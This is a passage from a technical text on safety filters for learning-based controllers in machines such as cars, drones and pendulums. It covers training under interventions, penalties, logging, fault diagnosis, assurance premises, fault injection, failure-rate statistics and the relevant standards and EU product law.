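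The proof requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only if a command would take the machine out of the largest control-invariant set. It also requires that every run starts inside that set, that neither the machine nor the filter changes over time, and that the training method converges. Few real filters are perfect, because the largest set is hard to compute. Training may also fail to converge in practice, as the stalled runs on the cart show. Aliasing affects whether training converges, but the theorem describes only the result when it does.

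The theorem also doesn't give the raw outputs any meaning. If the best feasible command is (2, 0), the outputs (2, 0), (3, 1) and (300, 298) are all equally good once filtered. A model that outputs (300, 298) looks broken in a log, though it may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

### Learning while a filter intervenes

Krasowski and colleagues tested how a filter's handling of unsafe commands affects learning. They trained models with five reinforcement learning algorithms, ten times each, on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. One filter replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones, another replaced them with the nearest safe command, and a third restricted the model to safe commands.

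All three kept the machines safe. On the quadrotor, which showed the differences more clearly, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least, even though it discards everything about the model's output except that it was unsafe. Random replacement spreads the model's experience over the whole feasible set, while snapping places every corrected command on the edge, which gives the model far too much experience there and too little in the interior. Krasowski and colleagues also observed that commands on the edge tend to leave a small feasible set at the next step, so a few unsafe outputs in a row can leave almost no feasible commands.

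The result supports random replacement mainly for training in simulation. It gives little support for using it on a working machine, where passengers would notice the random actions. The two tasks were also simple balancing problems in which safe actions mostly perform well too. A fixed back-up controller combined with a penalty was also among the best methods, and it is much easier to build because it doesn't require computing the whole feasible set.

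Each intervention also raises the question of what to store for training. Krasowski and colleagues compared four answers:

- the raw output with the reward that followed;
- the raw output with that reward minus a penalty;
- the executed command with the reward that followed;
- two entries, one with the raw output and a penalty, the other with the executed command and its reward.

The raw output with a penalty worked best for both replacement and snapping. It gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unfiltered models. Storing the executed command helped with snapping but hurt with replacement, probably because a random replacement is often a command the model would rarely choose, and some algorithms assume that their training data come from the model's current behaviour.

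An experiment on a real quadrotor shows how this mismatch can slow learning. Fisac and colleagues started a learning controller in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so it first let the drone fall. The filter took over near the floor and applied full thrust. For a while the drone hovered at the edge of the safe set, and the filter repeatedly overrode the learner. The learner made little progress in this phase because the drone's movements mostly showed the effect of the filter's commands, not the learner's. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb away from the floor and keep control for longer, and learning sped up. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its assigned path, which alternated between heights of 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres.

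This was a single demonstration flight, with no comparison flight to measure the delay. The delay is a smaller problem than a crash, and a flight without the filter would have crashed within about a second.

Interventions can also halt learning when the back-up controller conflicts with the task. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* used a simulated cart whose back-up controller always steered to the centre of the track. When the task was to balance the pole at the centre, the model learned to work without the back-up. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors rose sharply.

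The paper's remedy is to blend the two commands, giving the back-up more weight as danger grows. Unless the back-up has full control, a change in the raw output still changes the executed command, so some gradient remains. The blended version kept learning in all three tasks. At the edge of the safe set, the back-up has full control, so aliasing returns.

### Penalising interventions

A penalty restores the missing direction if it grows with the size of the correction. The usual form subtracts

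w · ‖u − z‖²

from the reward, where u is the raw output, z the executed command and w a weight. The output (3, 1) is corrected by 1 in each command, so it costs 2w. For (4, 2) the correction is 2 in each command and the cost is 8w. The machine behaves identically in both cases, but the model now has a reason to prefer (3, 1), and a stronger reason to prefer (2, 0). A constant penalty would charge both infeasible outputs the same. It would tell the model that they are infeasible, but not which way to go.

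In the earlier example, where training got stuck at (2.5, 1.5), the penalty pushes the sum of the outputs down towards 2. From there the ordinary reward can lead the model to (1, 0). The push weakens as the output nears the limit, because the slope of a squared distance is zero at zero. Markgraf and colleagues show that a penalty applied to each output separately moves the model only as far as the edge of the feasible set. If the penalty is instead added to the reward, or used to train a second critic that predicts future penalties, the model can learn to avoid states where the filter will soon intervene, and its output can move into the interior of the set.

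On the cart, a penalty with w = 0.3 fixed all four stalled runs and did not affect the healthy ones. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested several ways of including the filter in training in *Safety Filtering While Training*, some of them on a real Crazyflie drone. They report that models that learn to account for the filter perform better than models that have the filter added only after training.

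Penalties don't always help. In all of these results from Markgraf and colleagues, the filter is part of the environment, and the weights are chosen to show the range of outcomes.

| Task | Weight w | Interventions per run, without and with penalty | Mean reward, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, randomised commands | 0.5 | 170 → 0.5 | −177 → −25 |
| Quadrotor, fixed commands | 2 | 194 → 46 | −49 → −43 |
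| Battery and heat pump, fixed commands | 1 | 17 → 0 | −16 → −23 |
| Obstacles, randomised commands | 1 | 57 → 100 | −19 → −50 |

The penalty greatly improved the pendulum result. With the battery and heat pump, it eliminated interventions but worsened the model's performance, so a low intervention rate is a poor goal in itself. In the obstacle task, the penalty led to more interventions and worse performance. An obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the best route ran close to the limits, and a model penalized for approaching them could not both avoid the penalty and do the task well.

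A heavy penalty also removes evidence that a limit is stricter than necessary, because the model learns to stay clear of the limit and the intervention log stays empty. Without the penalty, the model would keep running into the limit, and engineers could notice. They can guard against this loss of evidence by occasionally training a copy in simulation with a small penalty and comparing its reward with that of the working model.

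### When the controller doesn't know what was executed

Filtering can also make a controller behave incorrectly during normal operation, after training has ended. One form of this problem is integral windup, which affects controllers that add up past errors. Engineers have known about it since well before neural networks.

Suppose a controller outputs 0.5 times its accumulated error, and the filter limits the command to 2. An error of 1 that lasts 10 seconds raises the raw output to 5, but the machine receives only 2. If the error then reverses to −1, the raw output falls by 0.5 per second and takes 6 seconds to return to 2. During those 6 seconds the machine still receives the maximum command, although it should already be slowing or turning back.

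The cure is to feed the executed command back to the controller. At every moment the controller reduces its raw output in proportion to the amount the filter cut off:

rate of change of u = 0.5 · error − (u − z)/T,

where T is a time the designer chooses. With T = 1 second, the raw output in the example levels off at 2.5, and after the error reverses it drops below the limit in 0.7 seconds. A simpler version stops adding up errors while the output is at its limit.

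Neural networks can have the same problem if they have a memory or take their own previous output as an input. Such a network should receive the executed command and be trained with interventions switched on. Otherwise, the first real intervention gives it an input unlike any in its training data.

State estimators need the executed command as well. Many of them predict how the machine will move and then correct the prediction with sensor readings. Suppose the braking car's model outputs +3 m/s² and the filter replaces it with −5 m/s². An estimator that receives the raw output predicts that the car will gain 0.3 m/s in one 0.1 s step, but the car loses 0.5 m/s. The prediction is off by 0.8 m/s, and the mismatch looks just like a faulty speed sensor.

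Some models, such as the robot model π0, compute commands in batches. If the filter changes one command, the later ones in the batch were computed for a position the robot never reached. The filter can still check each of them for safety, but they may no longer make sense for the task. It is usually better to drop the rest of the batch and have the model compute a new one from a fresh observation.

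### What to record

A filter can send one command to the actuators and a different one to a log, so blocking an unsafe command doesn't require forgetting it. For each intervention, the log should contain:

- the raw output, exactly as the network produced it, including any NaN or infinity;
- the executed command, and whether it came from snapping, a back-up or a person;
- the check that failed, the limit in force and the amount by which the output broke it;
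- the times of the observation, the output and the execution;
- the state estimate and the sensor data behind it, for several seconds before and after;
- the state the filter predicted, and the state the sensors then measured;
- whatever else is necessary to repeat the calculation, such as the network's memory, any random numbers it used, and the versions of the model, the filter and the limits.

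If the limits are built into the network's last layer, the network never outputs an infeasible command, so an ordinary intervention log would be empty. Engineers should instead record the numbers that enter that layer. They should do this even if the layer is designed to map different inputs to different commands, because rounding can give extreme inputs the same command.

Ordinary steps are worth recording too, because an engineer who sees only interventions can't tell whether a feature they share, such as low sun, is also common at other times. Recording 30 numbers of 8 bytes each per command, at 50 commands a second, takes only about 43 megabytes an hour. Camera images take far more space, so a practical system keeps the last few seconds in memory and saves them when the filter intervenes. The logging should run separately from the control loop so that a full disk can't delay a command.

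### Finding the cause

An infeasible output usually has one of five causes: a sensor fault, an input unlike the training data, limits that are too strict, a sound plan that the filter wasn't designed to handle, or an error in the model. It makes sense to test for a sensor fault first, since a bad reading would invalidate most of the other tests.

Rerunning the recorded input through the same version of the model should reproduce the recorded raw output. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete, or something went wrong in the computer or the connection, and there is no point yet in asking why the model produced that command.

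The system should compare each sensor reading with an independent sensor and with what is physically possible. A car approaching a wall at 10 m/s gets about 1 metre closer in a tenth of a second. If the measured distance drops by 6 metres in that time, there is either a fault or a new object in front of the car, and a second sensor can usually show which. A reading that stays exactly the same while the wheels are turning is just as suspicious.

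Engineers can check whether an input resembles the training data by measuring its distance from the nearest training examples. They can also run several networks trained separately for the same task. If the networks' outputs agree closely on familiar inputs but now range from hard braking to acceleration, the input is probably unfamiliar. Agreement is weaker evidence that an input is familiar, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

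**Engineers can use the log to check the filter's own predictions.** The filter's limits depend on equations or a learned model of how the machine moves, and these may be wrong. If the car's filter assumes wet-road braking of 4.5 m/s², but the log shows the brakes delivered 5 m/s² in every dry stop over several months, the limit is too strict for dry roads. It would take many such stops to justify relaxing it, because a limit that is too loose can cause a crash.

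The predictions need checking on the commands that the current model produces. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from a simulated quadrotor. The filter's model of the quadrotor was fitted to data from flights under one controller, with only tiny random variations in its commands. Almost every command was therefore predictable from the state, so the fitting procedure couldn't separate the effect of the motors from the effect of the state, and it got the sign of one motor's effect on vertical speed wrong.

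A routine test would not have revealed this. On new flights under the original controller, the predictions stayed within their error margin about 95% of the time, as intended. Under newly trained controllers, they typically did so only 31% of the time in one task. Widening the margin to fit the flights under the new controllers made it 5 to 13 times larger, which left the filter with too little control over altitude to be useful. Collecting new data with much larger random variations raised the figure to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks.

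Some filters can run this test during operation. The filter of Fisac and colleagues, which made a drone back away from a fan, compared the measured acceleration with the range it had allowed for. With the comparison switched off, the drone hit the ground repeatedly.

**Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the filter.** They start from the recorded state and execute the raw output in the best available simulator. If any known controller can then bring the machine to safety, the filter was too strict, perhaps because it considered only one back-up manoeuvre. If only the model's own next commands keep the machine safe, the output was part of a plan. Maruyama's drone could appear to be in this second case if the filter's back-up brakes weakly. The plan may be sound, but it depends on the network carrying it through, so the right response is to find a better back-up rather than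 simply trust the network.

If the simulated machine breaks a limit even when the model continues to control it, and the sensors were healthy and the input familiar, the model has made an error. Engineers can then add the situation to the training data with a correct command.

| Cause | Typical evidence | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Readings that jump, freeze or contradict another sensor | The sensor, or the way the software combines sensors |
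| Unfamiliar input | Healthy sensors, an input far from the training data, networks that disagree | The training data, or the conditions in which the machine may operate |
| Over-strict limits | Many small corrections in similar states, a machine that performs better than predicted | The filter's model of the machine, or its choice of back-ups |
| Sound but unexpected plan | Unsafe if the back-up takes over, safe if the model continues | The quantity that the filter limits, or the back-up |
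| Model error | Healthy and familiar input, a simulated violation | The training data or the training method |

Causes can overlap. For example, a dirty lens is a sensor fault that also produces images unlike any in the training data. In such cases it makes sense to fix the earliest cause and see whether the interventions stop.

The cause of a single intervention is often unclear, but patterns across many interventions can reveal it. If one machine in a fleet has far more interventions than others running the same software, its hardware is the likely cause. If all machines have them at the same junction, the limits or the training data for that place are worth checking. If interventions increase right after an update, the new version is probably the cause.

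Comparisons of how often a filter intervenes should count separate incidents, not control steps. Suppose a filter intervened in 40 of 100,000 steps before an update and in 90 of 100,000 after it. If the steps were independent, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But if each incident lasts ten steps, there were 4 incidents before the update and 9 after, and a difference at least that large arises by chance about one time in four.

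### What a record can't recover

A good log removes most of the conflict between stopping a command and learning from it. The filter can be as blunt as safety requires, because engineers can study a command from the log even if the actuators never carried it out. This largely answers Maruyama's objection for engineers reviewing past incidents.

The record can improve only later versions of the filter or the model. If the drone had a sound reason to fly fast, it still arrives late. If the delay matters, as it might for an ambulance drone, engineers have to design a less restrictive filter.

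The log also lacks the outcome of the rejected command, because the machine never executed it. A simulation can estimate that outcome, but the simulator may share the errors in the filter's equations, especially if the same people built both from the same data. Engineers can sometimes try a rejected command under controlled conditions, such as on a test track with a foam wall, but this is practical only for a few important cases.

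A raw output also doesn't show why the network produced it. In the drone example, the target of 12 could be a way to make the drone fly faster, or it could come from an error in the network's estimate of where the wall is. An engineer can look for the reason by changing one part of the recorded input at a time and rerunning the network. If moving the wall in the input doesn't change the target but moving the destination does, an error about the wall is probably not the cause. These tests are useful because they show what the output depends on, but they don't fully explain it.

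How informative a raw output is depends on how the model was trained. If it trained without a filter, or with a penalty that grows with the correction, a larger excess generally means something is further from normal. If it trained behind a snapping filter without a penalty, (3, 1) and (300, 298) were interchangeable, and the size of the excess may mean nothing. Engineers who want to use the log for diagnosis therefore have to decide on the penalty before training, because later analysis can't recover a distinction that did not affect training.

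## Checking that no unsafe command can reach the actuators

An intervention log records the unsafe commands a filter has stopped so far. To claim that the filter will also stop the next one, engineers need an argument based on premises about the machine, the software and the wiring.

### The chain of premises

If a machine starts in a control-invariant set and executes only commands that keep it there, it never leaves. This argument applies to a real machine only if seven premises hold.

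| Premise | How it can fail | How the failure shows | What supports the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine starts in a safe state | Someone hands over control when the car is already too fast to stop | The first check finds no feasible command | A start-up test that keeps the model switched off outside the safe set |
| The limits are right | A hazard is missing, or the map puts the wall in the wrong place | An accident or near miss without an intervention | A hazard analysis, and a proof that the set is control-invariant |
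| The state estimate and the model of the machine err within stated bounds | A sensor drifts, or the brakes wear | The measured state falls outside the predicted range | Error measurements in all operating conditions, repeated while the machine runs |
| The check finishes in time | Another program occupies the processor | Missed deadlines in the timing log | A calculated worst-case time, and a timer that triggers the back-up |
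| No path leads around the filter | A maintenance tool writes directly to the motor | The actuator moves without a matching command from the filter | A review of all connections, and attempts to move the actuator without the filter |
| Nothing after the filter alters the command | A later stage smooths the command or converts its units wrongly | The actuator's response doesn't match the command | A comparison of the two at the actuator |
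| The back-up works when called | The brakes have failed unnoticed | Often only in an emergency | A proof for a stated set of states, and regular tests on the machine |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a failure at any boundary between parts of such a system can invalidate guarantees established elsewhere.

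The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, whether or not the failures are related. If each of the seven premises fails on one trip in 1,000, the guarantee fails on at most seven trips in 1,000. Effort spent on a more precise safe set is therefore largely wasted if the machine's brakes fail on one trip in 200.

### Where the guarantee applies

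ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) has the most detailed published requirements for this kind of argument. It requires designers to work out the filter's coverage, meaning all the conditions in which both a monitor can reliably detect trouble and a back-up can reliably keep the machine safe. Designers must also make sure that nobody uses the system outside those conditions.

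Suppose the braking car's sensor can detect a wall 40 metres away in clear weather and 10 metres away in fog. Ignoring errors and delays, the car's highest safe speeds are 20 m/s in clear weather and 10 m/s in fog, because it can stop within those distances from those speeds. If nobody has tested the brakes on ice, icy roads are outside the coverage at any speed, however good the sensor is.

Safety systems in real use often have deliberate gaps in coverage. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's collision-avoidance system does not act during landings or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also turn it off. They give its reliability as 98%. If that means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it is very valuable for backing up a trained pilot who rarely needs it, but if it were backing up a model that makes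 a dangerous error every five and a half hours, it would let one through about every 280 hours.

A hazard missing from the filter's limits is the hardest failure to find, because the filter doesn't intervene and nothing appears in the intervention log. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from a machine's picture of its surroundings. Every later calculation can be formally correct but rely on that incorrect picture. Engineers therefore need reports of accidents and near misses from sources other than the filter, such as passengers' complaints or recordings of hard braking by other drivers.

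### Margins for error and delay

After one step at +3 m/s², the braking car is moving at 10.3 m/s and has 38 centimetres of slack. That assumes perfect sensors and brakes that respond at once. If the wall is 0.2 metres closer than the sensor indicates and the brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, the car uses up

0.2 + 10.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.72 metres.

This is nearly twice the slack, and the car hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

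Even this figure is optimistic. The last command, +3, stays in force until the brakes respond, so the car speeds up during the delay, but the figure is calculated for a car that coasts. The table gives the distance each error uses up in this state.

| Error | Distance used up |
|---|---|
| Wall 0.2 m closer than measured | 0.20 m |
| Brakes 50 ms late, car coasting | 0.52 m |
| Brakes 50 ms late, car still accelerating at +3 m/s² | 0.83 m |
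| True speed 1% higher than measured | 0.21 m |
| Brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5 | 0.22 m |

When the car is still accelerating during the delay, all four errors together use up 1.48 metres. That is slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because weak brakes add more stopping distance when the car is going faster.

The filter therefore has to act earlier. It can allow for the position error by treating the wall as 0.2 metres closer, and for the delay by assuming that each command may last 150 milliseconds instead of 100 before the next one takes effect. At the starting point, 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, these changes lower the highest acceleration it can accept from +3 to about +0.95 m/s².

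These margins are only as reliable as the error bounds they are based on, and errors in operation can exceed the largest one seen in testing. If 1,000 independent measurements all had errors within 0.2 metres, the next one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error than any of them. At ten measurements a second, that means a larger error about every 100 seconds. Designers should add an allowance to the largest observed error and keep comparing predictions with measurements while the machine runs. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold estimated from tests is empirical evidence rather than a formal guarantee.

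A fixed margin also wastes performance when the sensors are working well. ASTM requires the component that checks incoming data to report each value's accuracy, precision, update rate and latency. A filter can use these figures to widen its margin in fog, for example, and narrow it when the fog clears.

### Meeting the deadline

ASTM requires engineers to account for the full time from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including detecting the problem, selecting and starting the back-up, switching to it and completing the manoeuvre. Engineers often time only the filter's own calculation, which may be the fastest part.

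On the pendulum built by Nesti and colleagues, the code that selects the active controller took between 0.1 and 3.1 microseconds. None of the 10,000 recorded round trips to the neural network missed the 4-millisecond deadline. If the trips were independent, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 3 late commands in 10,000, or four to five a minute at the pendulum's 250 steps a second.

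For simple code on a simple processor, engineers can calculate an upper bound on the running time by analysing the slowest path through the program. This is rarely possible for a neural network on a graphics card. A watchdog timer guards against overruns that the analysis can't rule out. It is a separate circuit that triggers the back-up unless it receives a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The filter should send the heartbeat only after it has completed a check on fresh data. Otherwise, a filter that keeps rechecking an old sensor reading could continue sending heartbeats, and the watchdog would not detect the fault.

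### Paths around and after the filter

Even a correct filter cannot block commands that reach the actuators by another path. Likely paths include a maintenance laptop, a remote control, a manual mode and a second automatic system. In the Uber car that crashed in Tempe, for example, the brakes could not prioritise between Uber's commands and those of the factory-fitted system.

The ASTM standard requires every command to pass through a single switch. The switch must always have exactly one source, and only the monitor may choose it. Testers can check the wiring by turning the filter off and trying to move the actuators from every other computer on the machine. The actuators should move only under the back-up's control. Testers should repeat this check after every change to the network or the software, because the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

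Later processing can also make a safe command unsafe. Nesti and colleagues averaged their network's commands over two steps to make the pendulum move more smoothly. This can be dangerous unless it happens before the filter. At the second step of the braking example, the filter might replace +3 with −5 m/s². Averaging that with the previous command of +3 gives −1 m/s², but the car must brake at 3.15 m/s² or more to stay safe.

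The filter should be the last component that changes the command. The actuator can use a checksum to detect commands corrupted in transit and a counter to detect old ones. Neither can detect a unit conversion error made before the checksum was added, so the machine should also compare its measured response with the command the filter approved.

### A back-up that has failed unnoticed

A back-up may sit idle for months, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the back-up has to take over. If such faults occur on average once in 10,000 hours and technicians test the back-up every 1,000 hours, a fault stays hidden for 500 hours on average, and the back-up is out of order about 5% of the time. Testing it every 10 hours reduces this to 0.05%. A car, for example, can briefly test its brakes at every start.

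ASTM requires the back-up's command to be ready when the monitor selects it, and recommends that a back-up report when it can't supply one. A working back-up can still do harm if it receives bad data. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation system could make the F-16's collision avoidance system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The collision avoidance system therefore stays inactive when it detects a fault in its supporting equipment, and the pilot continues to fly the aircraft. A machine without a pilot needs a second back-up that doesn't use the failed equipment, such as a brake that a spring applies when the power fails.

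### Independence

The usual argument for adding a filter relies on multiplying the model's rate of unsafe commands by the fraction the filter misses, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the model outputs an unsafe command once in 10,000 steps and the filter misses one in 1,000 of these, independent failures would let an unsafe command through once in 10 million steps. But if 5% of the model's unsafe commands come from a fault that also keeps the filter from detecting them, such as a dirty camera lens, an unsafe command gets through about once in 200,000 steps, roughly 50 times as often.

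**Separate hardware** prevents some faults from disabling the network and the safety software together. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip, with a hypervisor to isolate them. This saves space, weight and power. The hypervisor can contain a software crash or an attack on the network's operating system, and it can shut down a misbehaving virtual machine and restore a trusted copy. But it can't keep the safety software running if the chip overheats or loses power, which a second processor with its own power supply can do.

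**Separate sensors** matter at least as much. In the pendulum, the safety software reads the two angle sensors and passes the result to the network, so a wrong reading causes errors in both. A second sensor works best if it uses a different physical principle, since low sun affects two identical cameras in the same way. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right, so the filter should use the more cautious reading. A third sensor allows a majority vote. Falsified sensor data can defeat a check that relies on it or trigger needless shutdowns.

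**Limits in the actuator itself** work even if all the software fails. A motor drive can cap the current, and a mechanical stop can keep a valve from closing completely. In *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, a mailing-list discussion among particle-accelerator engineers, Henderson (2023) advised giving a model access only to the controls it needs. In the same discussion, Joshua Einstein-Curtis argued that a controller should not be able to output anything that might cause damage, and did not want to rely on write permissions as the main safeguard because they lie outside the controller and someone else may configure them. Pete Jemian advised building the safeguards before anything else.

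A fixed actuator limit, like any range check, can't replace the filter, but it can make the filter's job much easier. If the motor drive caps the car's speed at 5 m/s, the car never needs more than 2.5 metres to stop. Adding 0.2 metres for position error and 0.25 metres for coasting during a 50-millisecond delay brings the total to 2.95 metres, so a sensor with a range of 3 metres is enough.

### Fault injection

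Engineers test the whole chain by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and observing what reaches the actuators. They can feed the filter a NaN, freeze a sensor, delay a message, flip a bit in memory, stop a program or unplug a cable. Most of these tests can run in simulation or with the real computers connected to a simulated machine. Some must run on the machine itself, because a simulator may leave out the connection that causes the problem.

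Testers should measure the command at the actuator rather than rely on the filter's log, which could contain the same error as the filter. They should also record how long the machine takes to respond, since a correct response after the deadline is still a failure.

Testers cannot cover every combination of faults and conditions. With 20 kinds of fault there are 190 pairs, and testing each pair at every combination of ten speeds and ten distances takes 19,000 runs. Testers therefore usually search deliberately for the worst cases, which finds errors quickly but doesn't give a failure rate. They also inject faults at random, in proportion to how often they expect each kind in use, so that they can estimate that rate.

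Unnecessary interventions also matter, and ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the development of the F-16's system, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of letting an unsafe command through. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n with 95% confidence.

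| Independent trials | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be at most about 5%. If a failure occurs and engineers fix its cause, they can't simply delete it from the record, because the repaired system is a new system and, strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.

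The trials must also be independent. Running a simulation 3,000 times with identical settings counts as one trial, and the 3,000 commands issued in a minute of driving at 50 commands a second also count as roughly one.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place on ice, the record alone can't rule out a failure rate of 9.5% on ice. For the delivery robot with two back-ups, described earlier, 1,000 clean simulated runs put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the real robot often strayed too far from its path. More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem, because the simulation left out its causes.

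Fault injection measures how often the protection fails once a fault has occurred. To get a failure rate for normal use, engineers multiply that fraction by how often faults occur. If there is one fault in 1,000 hours and the protection fails in at most 0.1% of cases, an unsafe command gets through at most once in a million hours. The estimate holds only if the injected faults resemble the real ones.

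Some industries need far lower rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in commercial aviation. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Rates this low are credible only if engineers combine tests with proofs about simple components and with evidence that the components fail independently.

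### Layered checks in Google's data centres

An early industrial example of layered checks is the cooling system for Google's data centres that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described in an August 2018 blog post. The system had previously advised operators, but now it controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to search for the settings that would use the least energy. The model discarded low-confidence actions, and the system checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Conventional control rules served as the back-up, and operators could switch to them at any time. The system saved about 30% of the cooling energy on average.

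The local check protects against errors in the cloud software and in the connection, which the cloud check can't do. It gives less protection against a hazard that the operators overlooked, because that hazard could be missing from both lists. Commands are five minutes apart, which allows much more time for checking than the tenth of a second in the braking example. The design is sensible, but the post doesn't include how often either check rejected a command, so it doesn't show how well the design worked.

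Google and DeepMind later tried the approach at two commercial sites outside Google, working with the building-equipment company Trane. In 2022, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and listed keeping within the sites' limits among the main difficulties.

### Technical standards

The standard F3269-21, which ASTM lists as active, is written mainly for uncrewed aircraft and offers run-time checks as an alternative to the usual proof that software is correct before it flies. It leaves the level of rigour for each filter to a separate safety assessment of the aircraft. Designers comply by turning the standard's general requirements into specific ones for their aircraft and then testing those. A claim of compliance therefore means little without the numbers in those specific requirements.

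For other machines, the main international document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. An output filter without machine learning belongs to the last group. As a technical report, the document describes methods but does not set requirements.

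Requirements are to follow in a new series, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI says the series also considers how security threats can affect safety. The series is not finished. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Carmakers have a separate ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024.

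### Product law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Annex III of the regulation requires that faults in the hardware or logic of a control system don't lead to hazardous situations. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must also ensure that software-based safety systems record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

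The European Union is adding more detailed requirements on AI to the Machinery Regulation, in place of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, says that the general safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

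The new requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through back-up or fail-safe plans. It also requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. For systems that the AI Act covers directly, Article 15 takes effect with the human-oversight rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. The Commission may limit it for some products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

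Manufacturers have to derive a filter's maximum failure rate, sensor margin and deadline from their own risk assessment, because neither Article 15 nor Annex III sets them.
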